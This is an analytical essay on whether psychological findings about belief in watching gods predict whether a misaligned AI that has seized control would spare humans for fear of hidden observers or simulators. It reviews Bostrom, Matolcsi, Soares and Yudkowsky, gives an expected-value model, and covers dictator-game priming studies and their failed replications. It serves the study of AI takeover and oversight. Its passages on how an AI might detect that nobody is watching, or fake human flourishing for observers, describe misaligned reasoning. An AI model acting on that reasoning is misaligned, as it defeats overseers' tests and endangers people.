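# What evidence about watching gods can and cannot predict about a misaligned AI

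## Watching gods, hidden observers and the comparison between them

Many religions teach that a god sees what people do, even when they are alone, and punishes or rewards them for it. Psychologists and anthropologists have long asked whether believing in such a *watching god* makes people behave better. Some writers on artificial intelligence hope that a similar belief might restrain an AI that had taken control of the world from humans. The AI might still suspect that someone more powerful was observing it, and might leave humanity alone to stay in that observer's favor.

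The inference is that belief in a watching god restrains people, and an AI may come to think that something is watching it, so the AI may also hold back and spare humanity. It is far from obvious that findings about people can predict anything about such a machine.

### The AI and its possible observers

The AI discussed here is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflict with what humans want, and it is capable enough to take control from them. Writers usually picture such an AI as an *optimizer*, an agent that picks whichever action has the highest *expected value* given its goals. To calculate an action's expected value, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The probability it gives a claim about the world is its *credence* in that claim. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips. It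 would be dangerous even without any ill will toward people, because they and their planet are made of matter that it could turn into paperclips. An AI can also be misaligned without being an optimizer. It might pursue bad goals erratically, out of habits that it picked up in training.

In this literature, "sparing" humanity is a fairly modest demand. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) asks mainly that the AI leave people alive and free on Earth and keep them from wiping themselves out, after which it may take the rest of the universe.

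A *hidden observer* is an unseen being that may be judging the AI and could reward or punish it. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) lists galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) and divine beings as candidates, and calls them the "cosmic host". He thinks that such a host probably exists, and that anyone whose interests it can affect has a self-interested reason to respect its norms. Those norms might not protect humans. Bostrom raises the possibility that the host consists mostly of misaligned AIs, and notes that if such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, the host might well prefer that the next AI be misaligned too.

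Developers observe existing language models when they test them. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that its situation is a test or otherwise artificial. It is probably the closest thing to belief in a hidden observer that anyone can study in a working system.

Simulators get most of the attention, because there is an actual argument for them. The *simulation hypothesis* is the claim that our world is a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, did not argue for it outright. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation at our level survives to acquire enormous computing power; almost no civilisation with that power cares to run detailed simulations of its ancestors; or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. The argument rests on a simple fraction.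 Let $f_p$ be the share of civilisations that survive to that stage, $f_I$ the share of the survivors that want to run such simulations, and $N_I$ the average number of simulations that each of these runs. The share of people who live in simulations is then

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_p f_I N_I}{f_p f_I N_I + 1}$$

Since $N_I$ would be huge, the share is close to 1 unless $f_p$ or $f_I$ is close to zero. If one civilisation in a thousand survives, one survivor in a thousand runs simulations, and each of those runs a billion, the share is 1,000/1,001. Bostrom turns this share into a credence with what he calls a bland indifference principle, by which someone who knows that a fraction *x* of people like them live in simulations, and who has no evidence about their own case, should give probability *x* to living in one. He recommended spreading one's credence roughly evenly over the three possibilities.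 But he was counting people, and a misaligned AI would have to count AIs in its position, which depends on who would choose to simulate them.

### The supernatural monitoring hypothesis

*Like a camera in the sky?* (Gervais and Norenzayan, 2012) named the central idea on the human side, the *supernatural monitoring hypothesis*. Believers describe God as a social agent who perceives their thoughts and actions, so thinking about God may make them feel watched, as a camera or an audience would. A god can also watch people where no human can. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan states the underlying principle as "watched people are nice people" in his summary of his book *Big Gods* for Cognition and Culture's *'Big Gods' book club*.

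Norenzayan bases a theory of history on this. Until about 12,000 years ago, everyone lived in small foraging bands, where it was hard to misbehave unnoticed and cooperation could rest on kinship and returned favours. These stop being enough as a group grows, because more of the people one meets are strangers. He argues that "Big Gods", who are powerful, all-knowing and concerned with morals, took over the watching that neighbours could no longer do. Groups that worshipped such gods held together better and grew at the expense of their rivals. The gods of the smallest foraging groups, he says, such as the Hadza of East Africa and the San of the Kalahari, care little about how people treat each other. The causal order is open to dispute, since societies may have become large first and then imagined Big Gods in their own image.

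A believer who thinks of God might feel observed and behave accordingly, even if Big Gods had nothing to do with the first cities. Only this psychological claim bears on AI, because the historical claim is about many groups competing to grow, and an AI that has already seized control is not in that position.

Norenzayan does not think gods are essential, either. In his account, police and courts can do the same job. This supports the comparison, because if watching and punishment produce the effect, a simulator should work as well as a god. His account also weakens the comparison, because he thinks faith spreads through costly displays, such as fasts and sacrifices, which persuade onlookers that the faithful are sincere, and nobody makes such displays for simulators.

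Much of the laboratory work on the hypothesis reminds people of a god or an observer and then has them play a game. In the *dictator game*, one player receives real money and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. The two are anonymous to each other and play once. The first player is free to keep everything, so researchers take a gift as a sign of generosity or fairness. *Priming* means bringing an idea to mind, openly or unnoticed, before measuring behaviour. For example, an experimenter might give some participants a word puzzle with words such as "divine" and "spirit" hidden in it, give others the same kind of puzzle without those words, and then have everyone play. A *cue* is a word, image or sound that suggests someone is watching, such as a drawing of a pair of eyes.

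Both the primed and the unprimed groups include believers, so a difference between them measures the effect of being reminded of God, not the effect of believing in God. The behaviour studied is also giving money to a stranger, which is very different from deciding whether to leave a species alive.

### From simulators to "the fear of God"

The comparison between simulators and gods goes back at least to Bostrom's 2003 paper. He wrote that simulators are in some ways like gods to the people they simulate. They made the world, are more intelligent than its inhabitants, can monitor everything that happens, and can interfere even in ways that break its physical laws. They might reward or punish the people they simulate, "perhaps using moral criteria". The simulators might also be simulated themselves. Since no civilisation could be sure that it wasn't, every civilisation would have some reason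 to behave ethically, and Bostrom imagined a universal ethical imperative arising from self-interest alone.

He offered all this as a loose analogy. A page later he wrote that the best guide to how the simulators have set up our world is the ordinary empirical study of that world, and that the hypothesis should not stop anyone from going about their business. The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, argued that people who might be simulated should live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026), which proposes giving AIs a worldview in which something always observes them, cites Hanson's view.

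The pseudonymous author Darklight turned the comparison into a plan in *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, a forum post that was online by June 2017. In the subtitle, Darklight offers to make an AI friendly by means of "the Fear of God". Darklight addresses a newly built superintelligence, "Beta Omega", and argues that it is unlikely to be the first one anywhere, so an older one, "Alpha Omega", probably exists already. Alpha Omega's head start makes it dominant, especially if Beta Omega is living in a simulation that Alpha Omega runs. Alpha Omega also seems to be benevolent, because humans exist and it has not removed them. Darklight concludes that opposing Alpha Omega is futile and that Beta Omega should adopt goals that agree with Alpha Omega's.

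Darklight states the theorem in a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, there is a non-zero probability that a dominant, benevolent superintelligence exists. This is hard to deny, but it gives Beta Omega no guidance, because there is also a non-zero probability of a dominant superintelligence that would like humans gone. In the strong version, the benevolent one is more likely to exist than not, which depends on the evidence for benevolence. Commenters on the post challenged this version. One objected that if humans exist because Alpha Omega wants them to, then by the same logic they are miserable because Alpha Omega wants that, and an obedient AI should leave them miserable. Another pointed out that no superintelligence is visibly active in our part of the galaxy, so Alpha Omega is either absent or at best indifferent. The same reader added that an AI bent on causing suffering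 might have billions of years to do so before Alpha Omega arrived. Darklight replied that the progress of human civilisation hints at what Alpha Omega wants. That progress is weak evidence of Alpha Omega's values.

Darklight also anticipated the comparison with Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a modest chance of God's existence makes belief the better bet. The usual objection is that many gods are possible and their demands conflict. Darklight answered by weighting each faith by its share of the world's believers, which is an odd way to set probabilities for a superintelligence.

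Despite the talk of fear, Darklight's post presents a rational argument for a rational machine, one that would work, if at all, even on a being with no emotions. More recent versions keep the reasoning and drop the theology. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In Matolcsi's version, future humans simulate worlds like ours and reward the AIs that spare people, so an AI unsure which world it is in might decide that sparing people is the better bet. This kind of argument does not depend on any facts about human believers. Those facts become relevant if the AI does more than calculate and reacts to the thought of an observer in some of the ways that people do.

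### What would have to carry over

Using a finding about one kind of agent to predict another is called *transfer*. Here it begins as an argument from analogy. In such an argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two things are alike in known respects and one has a further feature, so we infer that the other has that feature or a similar one. These arguments can be very weak. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, just as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. The resemblances were real, but they left out most of what living things need.

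Bostrom's list of resemblances also covers only the observer. Simulators, like gods, made the world, see everything and can punish. But any restraint would have to occur in the agent being observed, and the list doesn't address how an AI resembles a believer.

Medical researchers often have to judge whether a result from one population will hold in another. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on patients aged 18 to 65, but killed a significant number of elderly patients in routine use. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, discuss that case and a nutrition programme that cut severe malnutrition among young children in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. The children's bodies presumably worked in the same way in both places. But in rural Bangladesh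 men did the shopping, some mothers answered to a mother-in-law, and families often used the extra food to replace meals instead of adding to them. Howick and colleagues examine the view that a result carries over insofar as the relevant mechanism operates in both populations. They doubt that researchers know this as often as researchers think they do.

For believers, the mechanism might work roughly like this. A community teaches a child that a god is watching, and the child comes to believe it. Later, something brings the god to mind, and the believer feels observed, perhaps afraid, and behaves better. A missing link could break this chain in an AI, as the shopping habits did in Bangladesh, but it need not. Howick and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Steel's point that differences early in a causal chain matter only if they produce differences further along. So the effect transfers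 only if its cause in humans is also present in the AI, or if some other cause produces the same effect there. *Why There Is Hope for an Alignment Solution* (Darklight, 2024) leans towards shared causes, arguing that AIs trained on data "suffused with humanity" are bound to resemble human minds substantially. Alternatively, an unemotional estimate of the odds of punishment might affect an AI's behaviour as dread affects a person's.

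Steel also described a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers have to study AIs to find out whether an AI shares the relevant mechanism, but if they already knew how the AI responds to hidden observers, they would no longer need the evidence about believers. They can partly avoid this problem by experimenting on today's language models, since they can hardly run the experiment on an AI capable of taking over. But they would then have to extrapolate a second time, from today's models to a much more capable one.

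The hope about AI also depends on the size of the effect. A slight push towards generosity would be a respectable laboratory finding, but it would not protect humanity if the AI stood to gain a great deal by getting rid of us. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, points out that predicting how large an effect will be in a new population generally takes stronger assumptions than predicting that there will be some effect, and that those assumptions need their own evidence.

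Believers and a trained AI differ in at least four ways that could break or alter the chain. First, people grow up among parents and neighbours who visibly live by their belief, and the restraint may depend on that upbringing unless training can supply a substitute. Second, believers may hold back because they are afraid, so the effect may require fear or something that functions like it. Third, reminders and cues may move people whose minds are usually on other things, but they might not move an AI that either always has the possibility of an observer in view or never gives it any weight. Fourth, if people show *weak consequentialism*, acting only partly on the consequences they say they expect, an AI that acted on them fully could be easier or harder to deter than a believer.

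## What an AI that calculates would need to believe before sparing humans

Suppose a misaligned AI has taken control of the world and is an optimizer in the strict sense. Its goal is to turn planets, including Earth, into paperclips. It decides whether to spare humans by calculating which choice would produce more paperclips. Fear, upbringing and reminders play no part in the decision.

The AI gives credence *p* to observers who reward AIs for sparing humans, and *G* is how much better off it would be with those observers for having done so. It gives credence *q* to observers who want the opposite, and *H* is how much it would lose with them by sparing humans. With the remaining probability, 1 − *p* − *q*, nobody is watching, or nobody who is watching cares. Sparing humans then simply costs it *c*, the value of whatever it could have made out of the Earth. The AI spares humans if

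$$pG - qH > (1 - p - q)c$$

An AI that accepts Matolcsi's offer gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation, so *c* is 1 and *G* is 10. If *q* is zero, the AI breaks even when *p* is *c*/(*G* + *c*), which is 1/11, or about 9%. With a *p* of 15%, its expected gain from sparing humans is 1.5 planets and its expected loss is 0.85, so it spares them. Now suppose it also gives 8% credence to observers who would reward it with ten planets for taking the Earth. The expected gain from sparing humans, minus the reward it would forgo, falls to 0.70 planets, and the expected loss falls to 0.77. The AI then takes the Earth, even though it thinks friendly observers are almost twice as likely as hostile ones.

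### Anthropic capture

Bostrom discussed an early version of this choice in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it *anthropic capture*. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation behaves in the way it expects the simulators to reward. He thought a young superintelligence had particular reason to suspect that it was in a simulation. It uses only a small fraction of one planet's resources, so it is far easier to simulate than an AI that has spread across galaxies, and a mature civilisation could run great numbers of such simulations with a tiny share of its computing power.

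How an AI behaves when it suspects it is in a simulation depends on its goals. Suppose it values each extra paperclip equally, however many it already has. In a simulation, it can probably do little about the number of paperclips, but in the real world its choices could decide what happens to galaxies. Bostrom expected such an AI to act much as if it were certain its world was real, even if it thought a simulation fairly likely. For this AI, *G* in the inequality is tiny compared with *c*.

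An AI that wants only forty-five virtual paperclips is in the opposite position. An extra planet is worth very little to it, so its decision can depend mostly on what simulators might do. Bostrom concluded that such an AI might hold back even when it could take over the world and would do better by taking over. He wrote that a boundary backed only by "the clout of a nonexistent simulator" might restrain it more than a steel door would.

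A reward scheme in the same chapter shows that a small difference in credence could be enough to make an AI obey. The AI gets 99% of its maximum possible satisfaction from its first reward token, 99% of what is left from the second, and so on. It always obeys if it believes that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and that obeying brings the risk below 1%. In Bostrom's scheme, human operators hand out the tokens, and he worried that the AI would not trust them to deliver them.

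The condition about goals is easy to overlook. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists anthropic capture among the ways of limiting what an AI can do and describes an AI that simply tries to please its simulators. But Bostrom thought a paperclip maximizer might ignore its simulators. An AI with modest goals would be easy for any observer to sway, including one who wanted humans dead. When *c* is close to zero, the AI's choice depends almost entirely on whether *pG* is larger than *qH*.

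### Matolcsi's offer and Soares's objections

Matolcsi tries to make *G* large for the paperclip maximizer too, by rewarding it outside the simulation. In his proposal, future humans who have settled a large part of the universe watch what each simulated AI does once it has taken over. If it spares people and rewrites its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, the best it can expect is a server to run on. The AI has to rewrite itself before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. Otherwise an AI in the real world could wait, discover that nobody was watching, and go back on the deal.

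The ten planets are a placeholder. Sparing the Earth may require giving up much more than one planet, because the fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and each year of delay puts some galaxies out of reach for ever. Using calculations by the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi estimates that a one-year delay would lose one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, or at most one part in 100 million if aliens are also expanding towards us. He thinks enough people would care about saving their families that the survivors would give up more than that, perhaps some fraction of a ten-millionth of everything they own. A full ten-millionth would be ten times the larger loss, which brings the break-even *p* back to 1/11, because *p* depends only on the ratio of *G* to *c*.

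The AI researcher Nate Soares had already criticized the idea of bargaining with a misaligned AI in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He argued that a paperclip maximizer cooperates only when cooperating gets it more paperclips. Much of his post is about people who have the AI locked in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. In his view, they can't rely on the AI's promise unless they understand its mind well enough to tell whether it will keep its word, and people who understood minds that well could build an AI with good goals instead. Matolcsi's offer avoids this objection because his simulators can watch what the AI does and reward it afterwards.

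Soares also wrote that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi found this unconvincing because an AI wondering who would want to simulate Earth on the brink of an AI takeover would soon think of the descendants of people who had lived through that moment and feared it.

Soares made his more serious objections in online comments. One was that there might be too few survivors who could pay. He was assuming that quantum mechanics produces many branches of the world, in which different outcomes occur. Someone may reasonably give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that 20% of the branches starting today will succeed, because the result may be almost settled already without our knowing which way. If success is 75 lucky coin flips away, it happens in about one branch in 38 billion trillion, and the survivors there could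 hardly buy the rest of us a single star with everything they had.

Matolcsi answered that the payers need not branch off from today's world. They could be any sufficiently similar civilisation, including versions of ours that diverged 200 years ago. He added that quantum chance affects who is born, so anyone who thinks it barely changes the outcome should also doubt that their own work on AI safety changes it much. Soares granted that 75 coin-flips could change a great deal over fifty years, but he remained pessimistic about the last few years before a takeover.

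A second objection was that the survivors could not know which AIs to make offers to. Misaligned AIs could have different goals, such as making paperclips or giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would never have met them. Matolcsi's simulators would sample from the AIs that civilisations like ours tend to build, so that each kind would receive offers about as often as it arose. Soares doubted that they could get the proportions right, but he conceded after he and Matolcsi had begun working out the terms of a bet. He accepted that the simulators could wait until real aliens in their own territory were about to launch a misaligned AI, and then use that one.

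Soares guessed that the survivors would rather spend their resources on themselves than reward the AI, and another commenter pointed out that nobody alive today can bind people in the far future to a promise. Matolcsi expected that his future self would keep his word anyway, since doing so would take only a tiny fraction of what he owned. Someone else in the discussion replied that an AI might give people a 50% chance of keeping the promise and would still take the deal. That is right if the AI's probability of being in a simulation, *p*, is high enough. A 50% chance of ten planets is worth five, so the break-even *p* rises from 9% to about 17%.

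The remaining disagreement was mostly about quantities. Soares agreed that if survivors hold one part in *X* of reality and devote one part in *Y* of their share to the AI's goals, their offer is worthwhile to the AI whenever 1/(*XY*) of a universe is more than it would lose by preserving the humans. Another participant guessed that evolved creatures of all kinds control about 1% of reality and would devote a millionth of that to rescuing others. This comes to one part in 100 million, the same as Matolcsi's upper estimate of what the AI would lose from a single year's delay. The figure is a product of two guesses, and it would leave the AI indifferent between sparing humans and not.

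The two also differed over whether the number of simulations matters. Soares argued that an AI that cares about the outside world gains nothing from the number of its copies, so a million simulations that offer ten planets each are worth as much to it as one that offers ten million. Matolcsi accepted this for an ideal optimizer but still favored the million simulations, because the first AI to take over might not be ideal, and a less careful reasoner might be more swayed by the thought that it was probably in a simulation.

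### Observers who want something else

The forum post *Alignment by default* starts from a number given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If an AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that the Earth still got its sunlight would mean giving up 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's energy. The post argues that the AI would surely assign a higher probability than that to someone testing whether it would spare its creators.

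This argument is strong when *q* is zero. If the observers could give or withhold as much as the AI's entire income, a *p* of about one in two billion would be enough for the AI to spare humans.

A commenter replied by listing other things the simulators might be testing for, such as willingness to kill one's creators or skill at designing solar collectors. If *H* is as large as *G* and the credences are small, *p* has to exceed *q* by roughly *c*/*G* for the AI to spare humans. The choice now depends almost entirely on whether *p* is larger than *q*, and hardly at all on the small loss from giving up the sunlight, which had seemed to settle the matter. An AI with a *p* of 0.1% and a *q* of 0.2% would take the sunlight, although its *p* is more than two million times the original break-even figure.

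The post's author answered that a test of sparing humans is much more natural to run than a test of killing them, and that in most other simulations the fate of the humans would be a by-product. This answer has some merit. A simulator interested in solar collectors would barely notice a loss of 4.5 ten-billionths, so *H* would be about as small as *c*, and that simulator belongs with the observers who don't care. *H* would be larger if the prize went only to the best performer, since the slightest inefficiency could then lose everything. The commenter could also still describe other cases in which *H* is large. For example, a more powerful AI might be rehearsing ways to get rid of humanity and plan to use whichever worked best. The author admitted to being "approximately completely unsure" which set of possibilities outweighs the other.

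Matolcsi has one piece of evidence for *p* that has no counterpart for *q*. He has said publicly that he would reward AIs for sparing people, and he wrote his post largely so that a future AI could read it. A commenter objected that an AI that had taken over could run far more simulations and reward its younger selves for ignoring us. Matolcsi replied that rewards take far more resources than simulations. A paperclip maximizer has no reason to give up ten planets to gain one, whereas some humans would gladly give up ten to save the Earth. This is a good reason to expect those humans to offer larger rewards than such an AI would. It doesn't apply to observers whose wishes we cannot guess, such as Bostrom's cosmic host, which might prefer the next AI to be misaligned.

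### Could the AI tell that nobody is watching?

Yudkowsky and Soares challenge *p* itself in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are responding to a plan they have heard from AI researchers, which is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it can never be sure it has reached the real world.

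They expect the AI to notice when it has reached the real world. The real world contains a plausible account of where the AI came from, its physical laws are simple enough that it looks like a whole universe, and it has far more computing power than the AI needs to run. It also responds in ways that are hard to fake. Suppose the AI makes a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, and over the next day a billion human-level trades follow in response. Its operators could hardly generate that many intelligent trades themselves, though they could easily generate a billion stupid ones.

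All this is evidence against simulators with roughly our own technology, but a civilisation that had settled galaxies could presumably simulate a stock market. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a superintelligence might worry a little about such advanced simulators, but they see no reason for it to think that those simulators care what happens to humans. They also argue that an AI just starting to expand would find the materials on its home planet especially useful, which makes *c* largest at about the time the AI has to choose. And they argue that the remote chance of an observer who loves humans is offset by the equally remote chance of an alien who would be upset to find them alive.

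*Alignment by default* argues instead that a rational AI would not lower its *p* at all when it sees signs that nobody is watching. The test would be meant to find AIs that can be trusted in the real world, where they will see such signs, so an AI that relaxes when it sees them fails. Matolcsi's demand for an early change to the AI's code relies on the same reasoning. But the AI has a reason to bind itself in this way only if its *p* was high enough, compared with *q*, before it looked at the evidence, so the inequality still applies to that earlier *p*.

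### Sparing one's creators as a policy

The hidden observers might also be real civilisations and their AIs, which an AI that spreads through space may one day meet. They may judge it partly by how it treated the species that built it. Keeping humans alive would show restraint and take few resources, and killing them would be impossible to undo. How much this should influence an AI depends on its *decision theory*, the rule it uses to connect its actions with the outcomes it wants.

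*Causal decision theory* recommends the action that causes the best results. An AI that follows it spares humans only if doing so would cause a result it prefers, such as avoiding retaliation from aliens. It can also respond to Matolcsi's simulations, because if it doesn't know whether it is in one, sparing humans may cause the simulators to reward it.

An AI that follows *evidential decision theory* takes the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Sparing humans would be good news if AIs that keep their creators alive tend to get on well with their neighbours, but killing them would be good news if ruthless AIs are the ones that tend to survive.

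An agent following *functional decision theory* chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure does wherever that procedure is used, including in simulations of the agent and in other people's predictions about it. Such an AI might spare humans for the sake of a distant civilisation that had predicted its choice accurately without ever running a simulation. It might also reason that similar AIs elsewhere will treat their creators as it treats its own, but this would give it a reason to spare humans only if it wanted those creators spared. The inequality has the same form under all three theories, which differ in what the AI may count as a result of its choice when it fills in *p*, *q*, *G* and *H*.

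The hope about neighbours has weak points whichever theory the AI follows. Yudkowsky and Soares expect advanced AIs to make deals with one another for benefits that each can verify, and they think humans are not smart enough to take part. If they are right, killing us would no more mark an AI as a traitor than clearing a forest would. A distant observer would also struggle to tell a flourishing human population from one that the AI forced to appear happy. An AI that cares only about its reputation will fake our flourishing if that takes fewer resources than sparing us.

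### Threats and offers

Matolcsi's simulators offer a reward. Watching gods often promise rewards too, but they mostly threaten people who steal and lie with illness, misfortune or hell. Rewards and threats count equally in the inequality, since gaining ten planets and avoiding the loss of ten both make *G* equal to 10. However, a sufficiently sophisticated AI might respond to them differently.

In this debate, a threat is a plan to make an agent worse off if it refuses a demand, made in order to influence it. An observer deciding whether to threaten an AI will want to predict how the AI would react. If the AI would give in, threatening it works, and it can expect more threats. If it would never give in, the observer would use up resources punishing it and gain nothing, so a sensible observer leaves it alone. An AI that follows functional decision theory takes such predictions into account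 when it chooses. It may therefore decide never to give in, and so give the threatened ten planets no weight, even though giving in would leave it better off once a particular observer had made a threat and meant it.

Some observers might punish whether or not punishment works. Soares allows that an AI could sensibly yield to them, as long as yielding would not tempt others to make themselves into stubborn punishers and hide that they had done so. This exception could cover a god who punishes the wicked because they deserve it, since that god is not trying to influence anyone and would punish despite defiance. A god who punishes to keep people in line, however, is making a threat. A believer who fears hell has little reason to ask which kind of god runs it, but this AI might yield to the first kind and defy the second.

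Matolcsi tries to make his proposal an offer rather than a threat. His simulators would still normally give an AI that refused the deal a server to run on, and he wants every AI they create to end up glad to exist. Soares objects that an AI that cares about the experiences of all its copies might have been better off if nobody had created so many of them to put pressure on it. He expects such an AI to see the whole scheme as a threat and ignore it.

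A real AI may not follow any of this reasoning. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed a paper on the theory by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal that rejected it, argues that their account is wrong. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that we have no strong reason to expect AIs to settle on similar ways of bargaining, and that even AIs which reason in terms of policies would still have incentives to make conflicting commitments. So an AI might ignore threats, give in to them, or make its own. Still, if believers behave well because they fear punishment, they are responding to the kind of incentive that a calculating AI has the most reason to disregard.

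None of the terms in the inequality depends on how people behave when they think a god is watching. The values of *p* and *q* depend on who is out there and what they want, *G* and *H* on what they would give or do, and *c* on how useful the Earth is to an AI that is starting to expand. Human generosity does affect Matolcsi's *G*, since someone has to want to give the AI something.

Findings about believers can bear only on whether a trained AI would reason this way and act on its conclusion. Matolcsi lists an AI's failure to do so among the ways his plan could fail. He says the AI might find it ridiculous to give up a real planet for simulators it has never seen, as some people who are very shrewd in politics would. People often fail to act on consequences they say they expect, and an AI trained on human writing might have picked up this habit, so it might believe in an observer and take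 the planet anyway. Experimenters can check whether language models change their behaviour when told the odds that someone is watching.

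## Experiments that remind people of God or of being watched

Psychologists can't randomly assign people to believe in God. They can compare believers with non-believers, but if the believers are kinder, that may only be because religion attracts kind people. So most experimenters use priming, in which they remind a randomly chosen group of people of God.

### The 2007 experiments

Shariff and Norenzayan reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *God Is Watching You* (2007). The first had 50 participants, recruited at the University of British Columbia. Half of them started by unscrambling ten sentences. Each sentence had five jumbled words, and participants had to drop one and put the other four in order, so that "dessert divine was fork the" became "the dessert was divine". Five of the sentences contained one of the words "spirit", "divine", "God", "sacred" and "prophet". The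 other participants did no puzzle.

Everyone then played the dictator game alone in a private room, with ten one-dollar coins to keep or leave.

People who had done no puzzle left $1.84 on average, and people who had unscrambled the religious sentences left $4.22. The most common choice was to leave nothing in the first group and exactly half in the second. Researchers often express such gaps in standard deviations, written *d* or *g*, to compare experiments that use different sums of money. This gap was 1.07 standard deviations, which is very large for an effect produced by a few words in a puzzle.

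The second experiment had 75 participants from the wider city of Vancouver, with an average age of 44. This time the control group also unscrambled sentences, but neutral ones, and left $2.56. The religious group left $4.56. A third group, whose sentences contained the words "civic", "jury", "court", "police" and "contract", left $4.44.

Almost nobody reported noticing a connection between the puzzle and the game. Researchers call this kind of reminder *implicit*, and one that openly directs people's attention to God *explicit*.

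The results for atheists were inconsistent. In the first experiment, the religious words raised their gifts by $2.95, more than the $1.88 for believers. In the second, where Shariff and Norenzayan defined atheism more strictly, the effect on atheists nearly disappeared.

Among people who got no reminder of God, how strongly they said they believed in God also did little to predict how much they gave. The correlation was 0.23 in the first control group and −0.12 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. Shariff and Norenzayan concluded that the hidden words reduced selfishness far more than professed belief did. But each of those groups had only about 25 people, too few to reveal a modest link. Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough later ran two much larger online experiments, reported in *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (2018).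 In both, religious people gave more than non-religious people, whether or not they had been reminded of God. In the first, the gap was 0.30 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. The 2007 experiments probably missed a similarly small link.

Shariff and Norenzayan offered two explanations for the effect of the religious words. People might have felt watched by a supernatural being and started to worry about their reputation. Or the words might have made people think of generosity and act on that idea without any thought of a watcher, much as the word "rude" reportedly makes people more likely to interrupt. A follow-up study found no change in mood or empathy that could explain the effect instead.

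The result for the secular words has at least two possible explanations. "Police" and "jury" could make people think of getting caught, but "civic" and "contract" could just as well make them think of fairness. Only the first explanation has much to do with hidden observers. Likewise, someone who gives more because "prophet" makes them think of generosity isn't responding to a possible witness.

### Attempts to repeat them

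In 2015, Gomes and McCullough published a replication with 650 participants. They preregistered it, committing to a design and an analysis before collecting any data. The religious group gave $4.28 and the neutral group $4.49, a small and statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. FORRT's *God Is Watching You*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records this attempt and a 2017 one with Japanese students as failures.

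Shariff and Norenzayan replied that Gomes and McCullough's participants were too generous to begin with. The control group had given away 45% of its money, whereas control groups in the earlier experiments had given between 14% and 33%. In their view, religious reminders make selfish people less selfish, and nobody should expect them to make people who already share almost equally give away more than half.

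The objection is reasonable, though Shariff and Norenzayan raised it after seeing the result. Billingsley and colleagues designed their preregistered experiments to address it. They recruited 1,909 Americans through an online job site, where participants could be almost certain of their anonymity. In the first experiment, each person had a dollar to divide. The control group for the scrambled-sentence task gave 28 cents on average, within the range Shariff and Norenzayan had named, and the group given religious sentences gave 27 cents.

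In the second experiment, participants could also take up to 50 cents from the stranger, which brought out more selfishness, as intended. The control group took about 3 cents on average and the group with religious sentences took about 7. The religious words didn't reduce selfishness, even though there was plenty to reduce.

Billingsley and colleagues also calculated that these results were 6 to 16 times more likely in the first experiment, and 9 to 20 times more likely in the second, if hidden religious words have no effect than if they have the effect that proponents expect. This was also true of the religious participants. Hiding religious words in scrambled sentences does not seem to make people more generous in the dictator game, and the original gap of more than two dollars probably resulted from small samples.

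### Why two corrections for publication bias disagree

A 2016 meta-analysis by Shariff, Norenzayan and two colleagues looked beyond the dictator game and scrambled sentences to other measures of behaviour and other kinds of reminder. It pooled 93 studies with 11,653 participants. Religious reminders had a moderate effect across all outcomes. In the 25 studies of helpful or generous behaviour, the effect was 0.27 standard deviations, which fell to 0.18 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished. Reminders had no reliable effect on non-believers.

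Van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, doubted that the correction was good enough. It assumes that researchers withhold results because the effects are small, but in practice they withhold them because the results aren't statistically significant. The largest studies in the collection had effects close to zero. Van Elk and colleagues also found at least 14 unpublished manuscripts that the meta-analysis had left out, only four of which had straightforwardly positive results. They then re-analysed the data with two other corrections.

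One of these, called PET-PEESE, fits a line through the results. It predicts the effect size of each study *i* from its standard error, which is larger the less precise the study is:

$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \, SE_i$$

If every study reached print, the small ones would scatter evenly around the true effect and the line would be flat. But a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. If insignificant results go missing, the small studies that remain will have large effects, and the line will slope. The intercept $b_0$ is the effect that the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. (If $b_0$ turns out to differ significantly from zero, the method refits the line with the squared standard error and uses that intercept instead.)

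For the 25 studies of helpful behaviour, $b_1$ was 2.38 and $b_0$ was −0.17. A study with about 45 participants has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the line predicts an effect of about 0.5. With 400 participants, the standard error is about 0.1 and the predicted effect is 0.07. At a standard error of zero, the line predicts an effect of −0.17, which was not significantly different from zero.

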